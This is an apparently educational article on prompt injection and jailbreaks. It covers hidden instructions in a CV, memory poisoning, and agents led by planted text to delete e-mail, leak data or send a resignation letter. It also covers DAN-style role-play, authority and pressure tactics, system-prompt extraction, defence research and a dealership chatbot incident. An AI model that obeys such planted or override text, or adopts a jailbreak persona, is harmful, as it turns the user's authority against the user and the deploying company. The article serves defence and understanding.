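# Recognising prompt injection and jailbreak attempts against AI assistants, and how users should respond

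## What are prompt injections and jailbreaks?

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are ways of manipulating an artificial intelligence (AI) assistant with ordinary language. Both act on the large language model (LLM) inside the assistant, a program trained to continue text. Companies use LLMs to build chat assistants such as ChatGPT, as well as tools that summarise documents, sort e-mail or search the web. A prompt injection is text that causes the model to follow instructions that the person or organisation it is meant to serve did not intend. A jailbreak is an attempt to make the model produce or do something its safety rules forbid. An attacker can sometimes do either with a few well-placed sentences, without breaking into a computer or writing any code.

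The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, keeps a list of the ten most critical risks to LLM applications. Prompt injection ranks first in the current edition, published in August (OWASP, 2026), as it did in both earlier editions. The ranking is based mainly on opinion. A vote among practitioners made up three quarters of the weight and a record of 6,639 classified incidents made up the rest, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that defenders work hard against it, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. That is plausible, but the count could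 also be low because practitioners overrate the danger.

### One context, several authors

The model behind a chat assistant receives more text than the user types. Before each reply, the tool's software assembles a single body of text, called the context, and passes it to the model. The context normally opens with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which might set out the tool's purpose, its tone and the requests it should decline. The user's messages and the assistant's earlier replies come next. The software also adds the text of any file the user has attached and any web page or e-mail the tool has opened. The model then generates its reply by continuing from all of this text.

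Early assistants had one user and one conversation. Today, as OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* points out, the conversation may include content from many sources, including the internet. Only some of these sources have the authority to instruct the model. The developer has it, and so does the user within the limits the developer has set, but the author of a web page that the user wants summarised does not. A human assistant makes this distinction without thinking, and would not cancel a meeting because of an instruction in a leaflet. An LLM has no such separation built in, and receives instructions and information as one run of text.

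### A CV that contains a hidden instruction

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), illustrates the problem with a tool for recruiters. With the intermediate steps filled in, the case runs like this:

1. The developer writes a system prompt that tells the model to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements.
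2. A candidate adds a line to the CV, addressed to the model, which tells it to set its earlier instructions aside and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate formats the line so that a person looking at the page will not notice it.
3. The recruiter uploads the CV and asks for a score, as on any other day.
4. The software extracts the text of the file. The hidden line comes out with the rest, because the formatting that concealed it from a human eye makes no difference to the extracted words.
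5. The software joins the system prompt, the recruiter's request and the text of the CV into one context.
6. The model continues that context. It may treat the candidate's line as one more instruction and recommend an interview.

The candidate has no account with the tool and has never touched its software. The recruiter has made no obvious mistake and receives an answer in the usual form. OWASP's *LLM01*, the prompt-injection entry from the first edition of the list, describes a version of the same case in which the model recommends the candidate regardless of what the CV contains. The employer may then interview the wrong person, while another applicant loses the place and has no way of finding out why.

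Step 6 is only a possibility because developers train models to prioritise the developers' instructions over anything in a document that looks like an instruction. The model will often score the CV on its merits. David C considers such training useful but doubts that any measure will eliminate the risk.

### What memory and the power to act change

In the recruiter's case, the damage stops at a wrong score, which a person can still overrule. The damage goes further if the tool has a memory, meaning information that an assistant stores and uses in later conversations. Suppose the recruiter's tool keeps notes between sessions, and the line in the candidate's CV tells it to record a false preference of the employer's. Even after the recruiter closes the CV, the note enters the context of each new conversation, and the tool applies it to other candidates. Respan, summarising the 2026 OWASP list,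 describes the result as a standing compromise, in which one successful attempt affects every later session that uses the same stored memory.

The other change comes with agents, which are LLM tools that can act, for example by sending e-mail, editing files or using a browser. An agent with access to the recruiter's mailbox could send the interview invitation itself. If the hidden line included the instruction, the agent might also send the other applicants' details to an address the candidate chose. David C says the possible damage from such tools is the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same functions. In one scenario in OWASP's first entry, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the tool follows an instruction in the page to delete the user's e-mails. The user's request was harmless and unrelated to e-mail, but the attack worked because the tool was able to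 delete messages.

Developers often design agents to make permission requests, in which an agent asks its user to allow or deny an action before going ahead. OpenAI, for example, says that it often designs its agents to ask for confirmation before important steps such as sending an e-mail or completing a purchase. This leaves the final decision to the user, so the safeguard depends on how well the user makes it.

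### Where the terms came from

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. On 11 September, Riley Goodside posted a series of experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known LLM. He asked it to translate a passage into French, but the passage was an instruction to stop translating and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt. Goodside then used a longer prompt to warn the model that the passage might contain directions meant to trick it and to insist that it carry on translating, but it printed the taunt again.

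The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) recognised that this was a practical threat. Developers were already selling products that attached a customer's text to a fixed prompt, so anyone who supplied the text could try to take over the product. He proposed the name "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone smuggles commands into a database through an ordinary input field. The phrase had appeared in a tweet that May, and the company Preamble had reported the weakness to OpenAI the same month as "command injection", but Willison's post popularised the term.

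A public demonstration followed within days. On 15 September a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet mentioning remote work. Strangers soon got it to announce that it would overthrow the president. Willison recorded that one of them also got it to recite its own instructions, which were to take a positive attitude to remote work.

In all these cases the attacker typed the text. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described "indirect prompt injection", in which an attacker who cannot reach the tool instead leaves instructions in material that the tool is likely to retrieve. They tried it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and on applications of their own. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and text on the page that was invisible to the user could steer the model. They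 described how attackers could use the technique to steal data, recommend fraudulent websites, falsify summaries or make the tool useless to its owner. They also anticipated that an injection could outlast the session by copying itself into the tool's memory.

These demonstrations, on the systems of early 2023, show that the attack works but are weak evidence of how often it would succeed against a present-day assistant. Willison had worried about protecting developers from malicious customers. Greshake and colleagues made a lasting contribution by showing that customers could be victims too, attacked through their own assistants. They also said that these attacks require less technical skill and money than earlier attacks on machine-learning systems, so more people might try them.

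### Competing definitions

Usage has never settled, and the same incident can be a prompt injection in one company's documentation and something else in another's.

OpenAI defines prompt injection narrowly, as an attack in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model by getting malicious instructions into the conversation. Under this definition, a user who talks an assistant into breaking its rules has not committed a prompt injection. Read strictly, the definition also excludes Goodside's translation trick and the hijacked Twitter bot, the cases that made the term popular.

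OWASP's usage is much wider and has shifted over time. The first edition of its list treated direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as two names for one thing. The next edition, in OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, noted that people often use the terms interchangeably but stated that "Jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection". The current entry still includes jailbreaking in the category, according to Respan. It defines prompt injection as any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. The injection is direct when it comes from the user, or from someone with the user's access, and indirect when the model takes it in from an outside source that the user neither wrote nor saw. Jailbreaking is the subset of direct injection in which the attacker wants the model to violate its safety protocols. The general definition does not require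 malice, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that a legitimate user's input can qualify. It would seem to cover a case where a user uploads a harmless instruction manual and the assistant follows the manual's instructions.

IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* instead treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as distinct techniques, though either can be used to help with the other.

Much of this disagreement comes from writing for different audiences. OpenAI's page is advice for consumers, whose main threat is outsiders. OWASP writes for developers and security teams, who have to worry about hostile customers as much as hostile web pages.

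The definitions here are close to OWASP's. "Prompt injection" covers text from anyone, including the user, that causes a model to follow instructions that the person or organisation it works for did not intend. A direct injection enters through the chat itself, whether the attacker types it or tricks a user into doing so. An indirect injection sits in content that the model reads for its user, such as a web page, a file or an e-mail. Unlike in OWASP's scheme, "jailbreak" refers only to the aim of getting past the safety rules, however the text arrives. The two categories overlap. The hidden line in the CV is an indirect injection but not a jailbreak, because no safety rule forbids recommending a candidate. A user who coaxes forbidden material out of a company's chatbot has carried out a jailbreak by direct injection. Hidden text in a web page that has the same effect is a jailbreak by indirect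 injection, which has no obvious place in OWASP's scheme.

### Attackers, carriers and victims

The user can be the attacker, the victim, or someone who unknowingly passes on somebody else's text. The cases below draw mostly on Greshake and colleagues and on the first entry in OWASP's list.

| Case | Attacker | Where the text enters | Victim | Can the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user talks a chat assistant into producing forbidden material | The user | The chat | The provider, and anyone against whom the user turns the material | Yes, the user wrote it |
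| A customer gets a support chatbot to disregard its system prompt and search private records | The user | The chat | The company, and the people in its records | Yes, the user wrote it |
| Someone copies a passage from a website and pastes it into a chat | The website's owner, with the user as carrier | The chat | The user | Yes, but only by reading the whole passage before sending it |
| A recruiter's tool scores a CV with a hidden line | The candidate | An uploaded file | The employer and the other applicants | Usually not |
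| An assistant summarises a web page and leaks the conversation to the page's author | The page's author | A web page | The user | Not if the page hides the text |
| An e-mail assistant reads a hostile message and sends it on to the user's contacts | The sender, with the user's account as carrier | An incoming e-mail | The user, then the contacts | Sometimes, though the assistant may get to the message first |

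People are least likely to expect an injection in text they paste themselves. Greshake and colleagues cite an exploit in which a website secretly adds an instruction to whatever a visitor copies from it. When the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT as part of a question, the attacker's instruction becomes part of the user's own message, and the tool has little to distinguish it from a request the user wrote. The researchers also suggest a cruder method that needs no website, in which the attacker circulates a prompt in a language the reader doesn't know and promises an astonishing answer to get people to try it.

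A prompt injection can spread by e-mail without the user doing anything. Greshake and colleagues warned that an assistant that can both read and send messages could read a hostile message and pass its instructions on to everyone in the user's address book. If the recipients use similar assistants, the text can spread from mailbox to mailbox like a computer worm, with each new victim receiving it from someone they know.

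## How do these attacks differ from traditional software attacks?

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. Both attacks exploit the same mistake, which is joining trusted instructions and a stranger's text into one string. Developers have known for more than twenty years that they can prevent SQL injection by changing how a program sends its requests to the database, but nobody has found a change that prevents prompt injection in an LLM.

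### How SQL injection works

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose a bank's website has a box for a customer's name, and the program behind it builds a command by pasting the name between two quotation marks:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'`

The database returns Tom's balance. The quotation marks tell it where the name begins and ends, but nothing prevents a visitor from typing a quotation mark as part of the name. If someone enters `tom' or '1'='1`, the program pastes that in as usual, and the command becomes:

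`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'`

The quotation mark after "tom" ends the name early, so the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. It now looks for every record where the name is Tom or one equals one. The second condition is always true, so the visitor gets everybody's balance.

A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the command and the name apart. The developer writes the command with a placeholder:

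`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

The developer fixes the whole command in advance and then passes in the name only as a value. If the attacker enters the same text, the database searches for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1` and finds nobody. This defence works without detecting the attack because, according to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a database that receives its queries this way will always distinguish code from data, whatever the user types.

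The fix only works where developers apply it. The database system MySQL has offered it since 2004, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). Two US agencies, CISA and the FBI, issued that alert after attackers exploited SQL injection in a file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations. David C writes that the flaw is now rare in websites, but it ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. Both can be true because MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software flaws, covers software in general, not just websites.

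### Why a language model has no placeholder

The recruiter's tool has the same flaw as the bank's website, because a line in the CV can act as a command. The obvious fix is a placeholder for the CV, and developers try to create one by putting markers around the document, labelling it as untrusted, or telling the model to treat everything between the markers as information only. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these measures as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

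Markers and warnings in a prompt don't separate instructions from data, because the model processes them as more text. An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, calculates from the whole sequence how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the end and starts again. A database engine handles commands and values differently, and a parameterised query ensures that it never executes a value such as a customer's name. An LLM makes no such distinction because, as David C puts it, there is only ever the next token.

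*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) explains that a standard model gives a word the same list of numbers whether it occurs in an instruction or in data. "Approve" therefore starts out identical in the recruiter's request and in the candidate's hidden line. Later stages take in the surrounding words, so the model can often infer that a line belongs to the CV. But it learned to make this inference in training, and the attacker chooses many of the words the inference depends on. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the speaker more by how the text sounds than by its label.

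SQL's grammar lets a database separate commands from values. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) notes that natural language has no such grammar. "Please send this to accounts by Friday" is an instruction when a user types it to an assistant, but in an e-mail the user wants summarised, the same sentence is information about what somebody else wants.

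The developer also cannot simply isolate the CV's text. A database can look up a name without interpreting it, but a recruiter's tool has to use the words of the CV to score the candidate. It must take the candidate's experience into account while ignoring any instructions the candidate has put in the same document.

Another option is to search for suspicious phrases, but David C warns against relying on this because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Filtering has a poor record against SQL injection too, and CISA and the FBI call it brittle and easy to bypass. Narisetty and colleagues extend the point to two other attacks in which data ends up acting as a command. In a buffer overflow, oversized input spills into memory that controls the program. In cross-site scripting, an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser. They summarise how the industry dealt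 with these attacks as "detection lost and structure won". That slightly oversimplifies the history of buffer overflows, which took about three decades of partial fixes to contain, as Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) recount in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*.

### The confused deputy

An attacker can also misuse a program that doesn't mistake data for a command. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run the company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics and where the company kept its billing records. One customer learned the name of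 the billing file and named it as the file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the bills.

The compiler had worked as designed. It held authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. Security specialists now call a privileged program a "confused deputy" if a less privileged party can get it to misuse its authority.

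Hardy proposed using capabilities instead of programming the compiler to refuse sensitive file names, because someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new file appeared. A capability works like a key that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The company gives the compiler a key to the statistics file, and the customer supplies a key to the output file. A customer without a key to the billing file therefore can't direct the output there.

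An e-mail assistant is in a similar position to the compiler. It has the user's permission to send mail, and it processes messages from strangers who do not have that permission. If a stranger's message causes it to forward a private file, the stranger has in effect used the user's authority.

David C argues that developers should think of prompt injection in this way rather than as a form of code injection, and that the LLM is a worse case than the compiler. Hardy could tie each of the compiler's actions to the right authority, but an LLM is what David C calls an "inherently confusable deputy", because nothing inside it reliably separates the stranger's words from the user's. Detecting attacks, training the model and marking the data all impose a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. These measures lower the odds of a successful attack, but there is a good chance that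 none of them will ever end prompt injection the way parameterised queries end SQL injection.

He therefore advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a lasting risk, to reduce both its likelihood and the damage it can do, and to beware of any product whose maker claims to stop it. If the remaining risk is too great for a system, that system may not be a good use for an LLM. He also fears a wave of attacks like SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to bring in safer habits, and companies are now building LLMs into most of their applications.

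### Which parts of the argument are forecasts?

David C's description of current models has much better support than the prediction about future ones. Standard models represent instructions and data in the same way, and Zverev and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which none of the models tested separated the two reliably. But a system that only predicts the next token could still learn to ignore orders in a CV nearly every time. It lacks a mechanism that enforces the distinction between instructions and data when this learned behaviour fails.

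Pant and colleagues, three independent researchers, have tried to turn this into a proof. They ask how well anyone could tell, from the model's internal numbers alone, whether a piece of text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is:

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how different the numbers from the two sources are. It is 0 if they follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The best possible guess about which source the numbers came from is a coin toss when TV is 0 and is wrong 1% of the time when TV is 0.98. The error rate reaches zero only when there is no overlap. Some overlap is certain at the start, because the word "the" gets the same initial numbers whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the numbers still overlap at later stages, after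 context has altered them. They also argue that training on a finite number of examples can't guarantee the right response to every way of encoding the same request.

The result therefore applies only where trusted and untrusted text pass through the same calculation and that calculation also decides what the system does. It doesn't cover models that process the two kinds of text separately, or systems in which an outside program authorises each action. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) contains another narrow impossibility proof, which covers filters that adjust prompts smoothly before they reach the model and leave safe prompts unchanged. That proof doesn't extend to systems that can reject a prompt outright.

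Neither proof gives the odds of a successful attack, and Narisetty and colleagues rightly distinguish a defence that offers no guarantee from one that always fails. They cite Anthropic's late-2025 results for its model Claude Opus 4.5 against indirect injections in coding tasks. The attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had carried an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time. Some test cases therefore apparently held out against repeated attempts, which makes the results slightly more encouraging than the climb towards certainty that Narisetty and colleagues describe. Even so, repeated attempts made an attack far more likely to succeed. These results are nearly a year old and don't show the rates for current models.

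Models may not always have this weakness, because researchers can change the architecture. Zverev and colleagues designed ASIDE, which applies a fixed rotation to the numbers representing each word of data, so "approve" in a CV starts out different from "approve" in an instruction. The software must know in advance which text is data, which is easy for an uploaded file but harder in open conversation. The researchers trained several small open models with and without the rotation, and didn't train either version to resist attacks. With the rotation, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

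The experiment is good evidence that architecture matters, but it gives little reason to think a complete solution is near. The rotation marks where a word came from, though the model still has to learn what to do with that information. The tests also used standard collections of attacks, so they don't show how well ASIDE would withstand attacks designed specifically against it.

Rules enforced outside the model can protect a system even when the model fails. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested nine ways of protecting secrets in a system prompt with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, while a separate program that checked the model's replies against fixed rules leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which has a commercial interest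 in the result, and the program's task was unusually easy because it was searching for a known secret.

David C's claim that current models enforce no boundary is therefore well supported. His view that there may never be a complete fix is a reasonable forecast for models of the present design, and he mostly presents it as a forecast.

### How the attacks compare with phishing and malware

OpenAI makes a similar forecast but compares prompt injection to online scams. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, a post of 22 December 2025 about the agent in its Atlas browser, the company calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" but still expects to reduce the risk substantially.

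The post accompanied a security update. OpenAI had trained an LLM to attack the agent, letting it test and refine each idea in a simulation before settling on a final version. In one attack it found, a hostile e-mail contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the e-mail while working on the request and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against such attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the new model to all Atlas users. It published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the changes helped. The admission that the problem will persist deserves more trust than the claims of progress, because it makes the product look worse.

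Prompt injection is similar to scams such as phishing, in which a message tricks a person into giving away a password, say, or opening a dangerous link. Both use ordinary language to obtain something the sender has no right to. One difference is that a provider can retrain a model and send the new version to every user at once, which nobody can do with people. But attackers also benefit when many users rely on the same model. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that a single hostile page can compromise every user whose assistant retrieves it.

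Brodt and colleagues prefer to compare prompt injection with malware (software written to do harm), because SQL injection usually affects a database, whereas a prompt injection can reach whatever the application has permission to use. They describe attacks that enter through a prompt, get past the model's safety training, persist in memory and spread to other systems before stealing data or money. They reviewed 36 studies and incidents and found many attacks that went through at least four of their seven stages, although the number appears as 21 in one part of the paper and 15 in another. The malware comparison describes the harm well, but it is less helpful for anyone who hopes to detect these attacks the way antivirus software detects malware.

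| | SQL injection | Malware | Phishing | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What carries the attack? | Text that contains database commands | A program, or a file with code in it | A message or website | Ordinary language in text, images or sound |
| Does it have a fixed signature? | Some telltale characters, but filters miss variants | Often, for known samples | Known addresses and sites, but the wording changes | Rarely, because attackers can reword it endlessly |
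| Does the same input always give the same result? | Yes, on the same database | Usually, on the same system | No, people react differently | No, the model's response can vary |
| Whom or what does it deceive? | Nobody, as the database executes a valid command | Sometimes the person who opens the file | A person | The model, and sometimes the user through its reply |
| What can a patch do? | Remove the flaw | Close the hole it came through | Block some messages, but not change the reader | Lower the success rate and fix the surrounding software |

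Antivirus programs compare files against large collections of signatures, which are patterns that identify known pieces of malware. Hostile instructions to an LLM have no such stable pattern.

The same web page may fail to manipulate an assistant in one conversation and succeed in another, because an LLM tool usually picks each token partly by chance and the rest of the context varies. A user who gets one normal summary therefore cannot conclude that the page is harmless. Developers who test a defence have to run an attack many times and compare the success rates.

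### Flaws in the software around the model

When a company announces that it has fixed a prompt injection, it may have changed the application around the model rather than the model itself. For example, a hostile document might get an assistant to put private details into a web address on the attacker's server. If the application opens that address automatically, the request sends the details to the attacker. The model's vulnerability to such documents has no complete fix, but opening the address without asking for approval is an ordinary software flaw that the developer can permanently remove.

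In January 2026, Microsoft fixed a flaw in how its Copilot assistant handled links by repairing the surrounding software. A patch like this closes one route of attack but leaves the model as easy to mislead as before. Some attacks on AI applications have nothing to do with prompts. Brodt and colleagues exclude buffer overflows from their account for this reason, even when the program under attack contains an LLM. Developers can patch buffer overflows in the usual way.

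### What updates and antivirus software can do

Users should still install updates promptly. A new version of a browser or assistant may fix a security flaw in the application, and it may include a model that is harder to manipulate. The provider of a web-based assistant can make both changes on its own servers, so the user may have nothing to install. Even an up-to-date assistant can follow a hostile instruction that nobody has tried before.

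Antivirus software may block a malicious program that a manipulated agent has downloaded, or a website already known to be dangerous. It is much less likely to catch an agent that e-mails a private file, because the agent uses the user's own account and has permission to send mail. It is also unlikely to detect an attack that consists only of a sentence in a document. If the recruiter scans the candidate's CV for viruses, the scan will probably find nothing, and the hidden line will still be there when the tool reads the file.

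## What tactics are used on a chat assistant?

People who try to manipulate a chat assistant tend to reuse a few tactics. They replace its task, claim authority, give it a role to play, pressure it, lead it towards their goal in small steps, or disguise what they want. All of these also appear in ordinary conversations, so a reader who recognises a tactic may still not know what the user intended.

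### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had labelled them that way. The paper is named after DAN, the best-known example, which told ChatGPT to play a character who could "do anything now" and ignore OpenAI's rules. DAN appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants began to circulate in other Reddit forums and on Discord about a month later. Some versions added a game in which the character lost points whenever it refused.

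Later prompts combined several tactics and grew longer. One large family averaged 934 tokens, more than twice the average for DAN and closely related prompts. Its prompts combined an order to ignore earlier instructions with a fake developer mode and misleading statements about what the model could know. Most of the people sharing jailbreaks were apparently amateurs, since 632 of the 803 accounts shared only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than a hundred days, and the most active refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

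Shen and colleagues tried 55 prompts from the eleven largest families on six models. Against GPT-3.5, the attack success rate averaged 68.5%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. The average overstates the prompts' effect, because the model also answered about 41% of the test questions with no jailbreak. The questions covered subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted at the time, including legal and financial advice, which the model often gave without a jailbreak. By November 2023, OpenAI had updated ChatGPT, and about 71% of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time, though the researchers found the new protection fragile.

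### Six tactics and their innocent look-alikes

In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts hand-written jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. Some exploit "competing objectives". Developers train a model both to do what users ask and to refuse certain requests, and the attacker writes a message that makes these aims conflict. Others exploit "mismatched generalization". A model learns to read many more forms of language than its safety training covers, so it may understand a forbidden request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

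An attacker can try to replace the assistant's task by writing that the earlier instructions no longer count and supplying new ones. This works because the assistant receives the developer's instructions and the user's messages in the same context. Ordinary users often redirect an assistant too, but they are normally changing their own earlier request, not limits that the developer set.

An attacker may claim authority, such as a job as a manager or a technical status like developer mode. The software around the model can confirm who an employee is when they sign in, but the model can't verify a claim typed into the chat. Many similar claims are true. A nurse who mentions her work, for example, is usually telling the assistant how technical its answer should be. A claim deserves more suspicion when it is meant to unlock something, such as a discount or another person's records.

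Attackers use role-play to get around a model's safety rules by exploiting its tendency to adopt a character when asked. The attacker may invent two characters, one of whom contradicts the other's careful answers, or a fictional world with its own rules. Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by meaning and found that most jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts for games and stories, which also ask ChatGPT to play a character.

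An attacker can also pressure the model by describing an emergency, setting a deadline or threatening a penalty, as DAN's points game did. NIST has no separate category for this tactic, but it fits under competing objectives because it exploits the model's training to be helpful. A false alarm can do more harm here than with the other tactics, because someone in a real emergency also writes urgently and may demand that the assistant skip its usual warnings.

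In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with harmless questions and goes a little further each turn. The assistant's replies become part of the context, so the forbidden request is only a small step beyond what the assistant has already written. NIST cites one such attack, Crescendo, which researchers first carried out by hand and then automated with another LLM. No single message has to look suspicious, so a reader may need to go through the conversation from the beginning.

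Disguised text is NIST's main example of mismatched generalization. The attacker encodes the request, replaces its letters with symbols, or translates it into a less common language. A person who can't read the message can often see that it is odd, but can tell little about its purpose. People who speak a less common language are not disguising anything when they write in it.

| Tactic | What a reader may notice | An innocent request that looks similar |
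|---|---|---|
| Replacing the task | A message that tries to cancel instructions its writer did not give | A user gives up on a summary and asks for a translation |
| Claiming authority | A title or special status, followed by a request for something other users can't have | A teacher says which age group a worksheet is for |
| Assigning a role or fiction | A story that drops away once the answer starts, leaving information that works just as well outside it | A novelist drafts a villain's dialogue, or a job-seeker rehearses an interview |
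| Urgency and emotional pressure | A deadline or threat in place of a reason | A parent asks whether a child who has swallowed something needs a hospital |
| Gradual escalation | A late question that the assistant would probably have declined at the start | A student moves from the outline of a subject to its details |
| Disguised or encoded text | Unreadable strings, or odd spelling only in the sensitive words | A programmer asks what an encoded error message means |

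### How NIST and OWASP divide the subject

NIST calls any attack by the main user of a system a "direct prompting attack", including both jailbreaks and direct prompt injections. In this scheme, a direct prompt injection adds the user's instructions to more trusted ones, such as the system prompt, so somebody could jailbreak a model that has no system prompt without injecting anything. OWASP, however, counts every jailbreak as a form of prompt injection.

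OWASP and NIST also differ on how to classify cases where a user unknowingly pastes in a stranger's hostile text. Under OWASP's current definition, this is most naturally a direct injection, because the text comes from the user. It doesn't fit NIST's direct category, which requires the main user to be the attacker. It doesn't fit neatly into NIST's indirect category either, because those injections come through a resource that the attacker controls. A company that classifies its incidents by NIST's terms will need to decide where to put these cases.

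Attackers no longer have to write prompts by hand. NIST describes programs that search for a string of text that makes a model comply, and set-ups in which one LLM writes jailbreaks, a target model answers them and a judge scores the results. A prompt found this way may also work on other models. According to Respan, the 2026 edition of OWASP's list added instructions hidden in images and audio files. These attacks don't have to resemble the famous prompts of 2023, so a reader who has learned to spot DAN could miss them. In March 2025, NIST judged from evaluations of leading models that they were still vulnerable to many of the techniques it lists.

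### Prompts copied from a forum, video or message

People paste a stranger's prompt because they hope for better answers, a hidden feature or some fun. Most shared prompts are harmless. About nine in ten of those in Shen and colleagues' collection were regular prompts. One of their sources, the browser extension AIPRM, offered ready-made prompts to a million users. Employers and teachers share templates too. A good template may run to a page and begin by assigning the model a role.

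These prompts are hard to check because they are long. The average jailbreak in the collection had 555 tokens, or roughly 400 words, and regular prompts were about two thirds as long. Few people will read that much before pasting it, so a hostile line in the middle can easily go unnoticed. That line may cause nothing worse than a strange reply, unless the assistant is an agent that can act on it.

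Shen and colleagues found that the comments under shared jailbreak prompts often discussed whether the prompt worked, so a newcomer can learn little from favourable ones about what else the prompt might do.

A jailbreak can make an assistant worse at a task it would have done without one. In one of the researchers' tests, ChatGPT gave a detailed answer to a request for campaign e-mails aimed at different demographic groups. When a jailbreak was added to the same request, the model stayed in the sexual character the prompt had given it and declined to write the e-mails.

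Before using a copied prompt, a user can check it for passages in a language or code they can't read and for web addresses with no obvious purpose. Instructions to collect personal details, skip a confirmation or hide something from the user are more worrying, because few legitimate prompts need them. A user who still wants what the prompt offers can usually restate the useful part in a sentence or two and leave out the rest.

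### Shared chats and custom assistants

When several people write in one chat, their messages normally go into the same context. For example, a member of a purchasing team might tell the assistant on Monday to treat a certain supplier as approved. If that message is still in the context on Wednesday, a colleague who asks for a recommendation may get an answer that depends on it. The colleague could scroll up and find the message, but may see no reason to. Teams also set house style and working assumptions this way, so the message will not stand out as an attack.

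Some tools may label each speaker, but Ye and colleagues' results suggest that writing style affects the model more than labels do. A participant who writes like the chat's owner could therefore gain some of the owner's influence.

A custom assistant is a chatbot for which somebody has written a system prompt, often with documents attached. Its users normally can't see that prompt and have to trust whoever wrote it. Shen and colleagues observed people combining jailbreaks with a model and releasing them as a service on prompt-sharing websites, so visitors didn't have to paste in a jailbreak prompt themselves. Anyone who opens a stranger's custom assistant may be using one of these without knowing it.

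People who build custom assistants also take a risk, because users may be able to extract the hidden prompt. NIST reports that, with certain models and datasets, researchers extracted more than 60% of hidden prompts using a small set of fixed queries. Users can extract text from attached documents in the same way, sometimes just by asking for it. According to Respan, OWASP has long advised never treating the system prompt as a secret. The same caution makes sense for attachments. A manager who adds a salary table to a team's assistant should assume that anyone who can chat with it can read the table. A new colleague who asks about the assistant's instructions, though, is probably just trying to find out what the assistant is for.

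### A car for one dollar

A customer-service chatbot takes messages from anyone who visits the company's website. In December 2023, visitors discovered what they could get the chatbot at Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California, to do. The software company Fullpath had supplied the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology.

Chris White, a software engineer, seems to have been the first. He asked the dealership's chatbot to write computer code, and it did. According to Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot*, White wanted to see how general the chatbot was and chose the question furthest from the dealer's business he could think of. After he posted screenshots, other people flooded the site. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reported that the chatbot also suggested rival vehicles such as the Ford F-150.

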